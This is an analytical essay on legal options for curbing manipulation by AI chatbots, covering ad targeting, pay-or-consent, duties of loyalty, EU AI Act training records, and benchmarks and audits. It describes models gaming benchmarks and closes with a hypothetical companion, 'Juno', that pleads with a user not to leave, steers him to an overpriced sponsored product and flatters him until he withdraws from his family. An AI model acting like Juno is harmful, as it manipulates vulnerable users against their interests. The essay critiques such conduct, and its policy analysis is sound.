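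The main objection to banning ads based on user profiles is that free services depend on the revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioural targeting sold for 52% less. If ChatGPT's ad revenue per person fell by that much, OpenAI might show twice as many ads or put more features behind a subscription. However, a chatbot loses less than a news site does without profiles, because users type in what they want. A company can show an ad for hiking boots below a question about hiking boots without using the person's history. This also limits how much the ban protects users, since a company might still choose an ad based on a single message sent in despair.

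### "Pay or consent"

A company can also comply with privacy law by charging users who refuse consent. In November 2023 Meta began offering Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between agreeing to personalised ads and paying at least €9.99 a month for a version without ads. It relied on a judgment from earlier that year, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company may offer an alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

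The dispute is about whether consent is freely given when refusing costs money. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in April 2024 that in most cases large platforms can't get valid consent if they only let users choose between paying and being tracked. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that filed complaints against Meta, argues that more than 99% of people agree to tracking when the alternative is to pay, although only a few percent say they want to be tracked. Both figures can be true of the same people, since someone may dislike tracking but not enough to pay €120 a year to avoid it. Meta can reasonably object to having to provide a service for less than it is worth.

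In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, for not offering an otherwise equivalent version that used less personal data. The fine equalled about ten hours of Meta's revenue. Meta had already added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024, and it agreed to present EU users with a clearer choice from January 2026. The regulators changed the product, but it took them more than two years.

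In the model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, adding an ad-free plan can leave naive users worse off. This supports the third option, a free version with weaker targeting, on grounds other than privacy, because it also protects people who don't realise they need protection. But the Digital Markets Act applies only to companies designated by the European Commission, so it doesn't cover a companion app with a few million users.

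### Separating ads from answers, and duties of loyalty

OpenAI promises to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers, but no EU or US law requires it to. The closest rule, in the blacklist of the 2005 directive, bans search results that hide a seller's payment for a higher ranking. The new Act would carry over this blacklist. A hotel chatbot that lists paying hotels first probably falls under the rule, but it can comply by disclosing the payment, even though its advice stays biased.

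A legislator could instead require separation, meaning that the model writes its answer before any ad auction and without access to the sponsors' names. Xu and colleagues have shown one way to build this. It would cost companies less than they might fear, since Ai and colleagues found that people prefer labelled ads below the answer. A shop's own assistant exists to sell, however, and customers don't expect a shoe shop to recommend its competitors, so the rule would make most sense for chatbots that present themselves as general advisers.

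In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a broader rule that would require companies entrusted with people's data and online experiences to act in those people's best interests, much as a lawyer must for a client. Under this rule, a chatbot could carry ads but could not recommend a flight at twice the price because the airline pays the chatbot's operator. Unlike a blacklist, the rule would also cover tactics that nobody has thought of yet.

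Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a doctor's income doesn't normally depend on making patients ill, whereas a platform funded by targeted ads earns its money from the conduct that a duty of loyalty would forbid. Managers also owe duties to shareholders, which can conflict with a duty to users. Richards and Hartzog answer that legislators can put the duty to users first. That would settle the conflict, but the duty would still be vague. A court would have to decide whether a loyal AI companion may say "I'll miss you", and until it did, careful companies would be at a disadvantage.

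A narrow version of the duty is already in the Digital Fairness Act. Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer, such as an AI agent that orders groceries. On first use, the consumer must choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a set price) or none. If the provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at William Fry, calls this "a duty of loyalty" in the form of a product specification.

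Requiring an agent to get confirmation before any purchase in which it has a conflict of interest changes incentives in a way that labels don't. An agent that takes commissions has to interrupt its user at every such purchase, while one funded by subscriptions can buy without interrupting. If people value convenience, they will prefer the agent without conflicts. But they may also learn to tap "confirm" without reading, as they did with cookie notices.

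Two limits of Article 26 are more serious. The article doesn't apply to a chatbot that only recommends a product and leaves the buying to the user, which is what most assistants do now. It also excludes financial services such as insurance, where it can take years to discover that advice was bad.

### Records of what a model was trained to do

Some manipulation comes from training, and rules about buttons or ads won't address it. The most relevant provision is in the EU AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for" and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

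With such a record, a regulator could have seen the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update and asked whether anyone had tested for flattery. A record can also settle arguments about motive, because it shows what a company was aiming for before anything went wrong.

Companies object that training methods are trade secrets. The AI Act keeps the documentation confidential to protect these secrets, so journalists and researchers never see it. A bigger problem is that only the model's developer has to document its training. A small companion company usually takes an existing model, writes a character for it and runs A/B tests to see which version brings people back. Unless it retrains the model very heavily, it doesn't count as the developer, so it doesn't have to record what those tests were for. Requiring companies to record the target of every large A/B test would fill this gap with little extra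 work, since they already write the target down to run the test.

### Tests and audits

Tests before release are harder to get right than records. A regulator could require every AI companion to pass a benchmark such as DarkBench, and companies would then train their models to pass it. Experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that better scores needn't mean less harm. An average score can also hide manipulation aimed at a few people. A useful test would have to include simulated users who are lonely, dependent or in debt, and report their results separately.

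Outside auditors can look for problems that a fixed test misses, but the evidence on whether audits work is mixed. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so an employer without a report may not have broken it.

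A voluntary audit can lead companies to improve their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' facial analysis software, which was much worse at classifying darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, reported that all three companies had since cut their error rates for this group, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had left out had high error rates. The auditors had no legal powers, but they named the companies and used a test that anyone could understand.

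Chatbot auditors would need, among other things, the system prompts, a sample of logs with the names removed, and a way to run the model with invented users. Letting auditors draw the sample themselves is the best safeguard against a company showing them only good behavior. Companies will object that this access could expose private conversations and business secrets. It could, but financial auditors routinely handle similar material under duties of confidentiality.

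### One product under all four kinds of rule

Suppose a company offers a free companion chatbot called Juno. Sponsors pay a commission when Juno's users buy their products, and the company trains the model on whether users return the next day. A user tells Juno that he is recently divorced and sleeps badly. Juno recommends a sponsor's $60 sleep supplement, though a pharmacy sells the same ingredients for $12. When he says goodnight, it answers, "Please don't leave me alone tonight."

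| Kind of rule | The pleading farewell | The supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Features and interfaces | China's rules forbid obstructing his exit. Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act probably would too. California and New York have no rule against it | Mostly missed, unless Juno lies about the product or hides the sponsorship |
| Disclosure | Missed, since he already knows that Juno is software | He learns that a sponsor is paying, but may buy it anyway |
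| Data and revenue | Missed by limits on ads. A general duty of loyalty could catch it | Article 12 would stop the company from using his insomnia to target him, but probably not his divorce. Article 26 would apply only if Juno placed the order |
| Training targets | The record shows that the company rewarded next-day visits, and a test shows how often Juno pleads | Missed if the preference for sponsors is in the system prompt and auditors see only the training records |

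A rule about how the AI responds when a user says goodbye would be the easiest of these measures to write and check, and it would fully solve the problem it addresses. It wouldn't save the user the $48, though. A label might, if he is willing to compare prices late at night. Banning the commission would remove the company's reason to recommend the expensive supplement, but the company would then need another source of revenue. If it switched to a $10 subscription, it would have less reason to sell him anything and more reason to pressure him to stay.

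If a regulator bans pleading, the company could also rewrite the farewell. Juno might say, "Sleep well. Tomorrow I'll tell you what I really think about your ex-wife." This polite teaser might well hold him longer than the plea did. Any company that trains its model to increase next-day visits may end up with similar farewells without intending to, and only an auditor who knew about that training target would know to look for them.

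A final version of Juno would pass nearly every test. It says goodnight politely, labels its ads, recommends the $12 supplement and uses none of its user's private data. But it also agrees with him that the divorce was entirely his ex-wife's fault, and he likes talking to it so much that he stops calling his brother. No feature is at fault, and he already knows everything the company could disclose. Testing for flattery before release could find the problem, but someone would first have to decide how much a chatbot should disagree with a lonely man.
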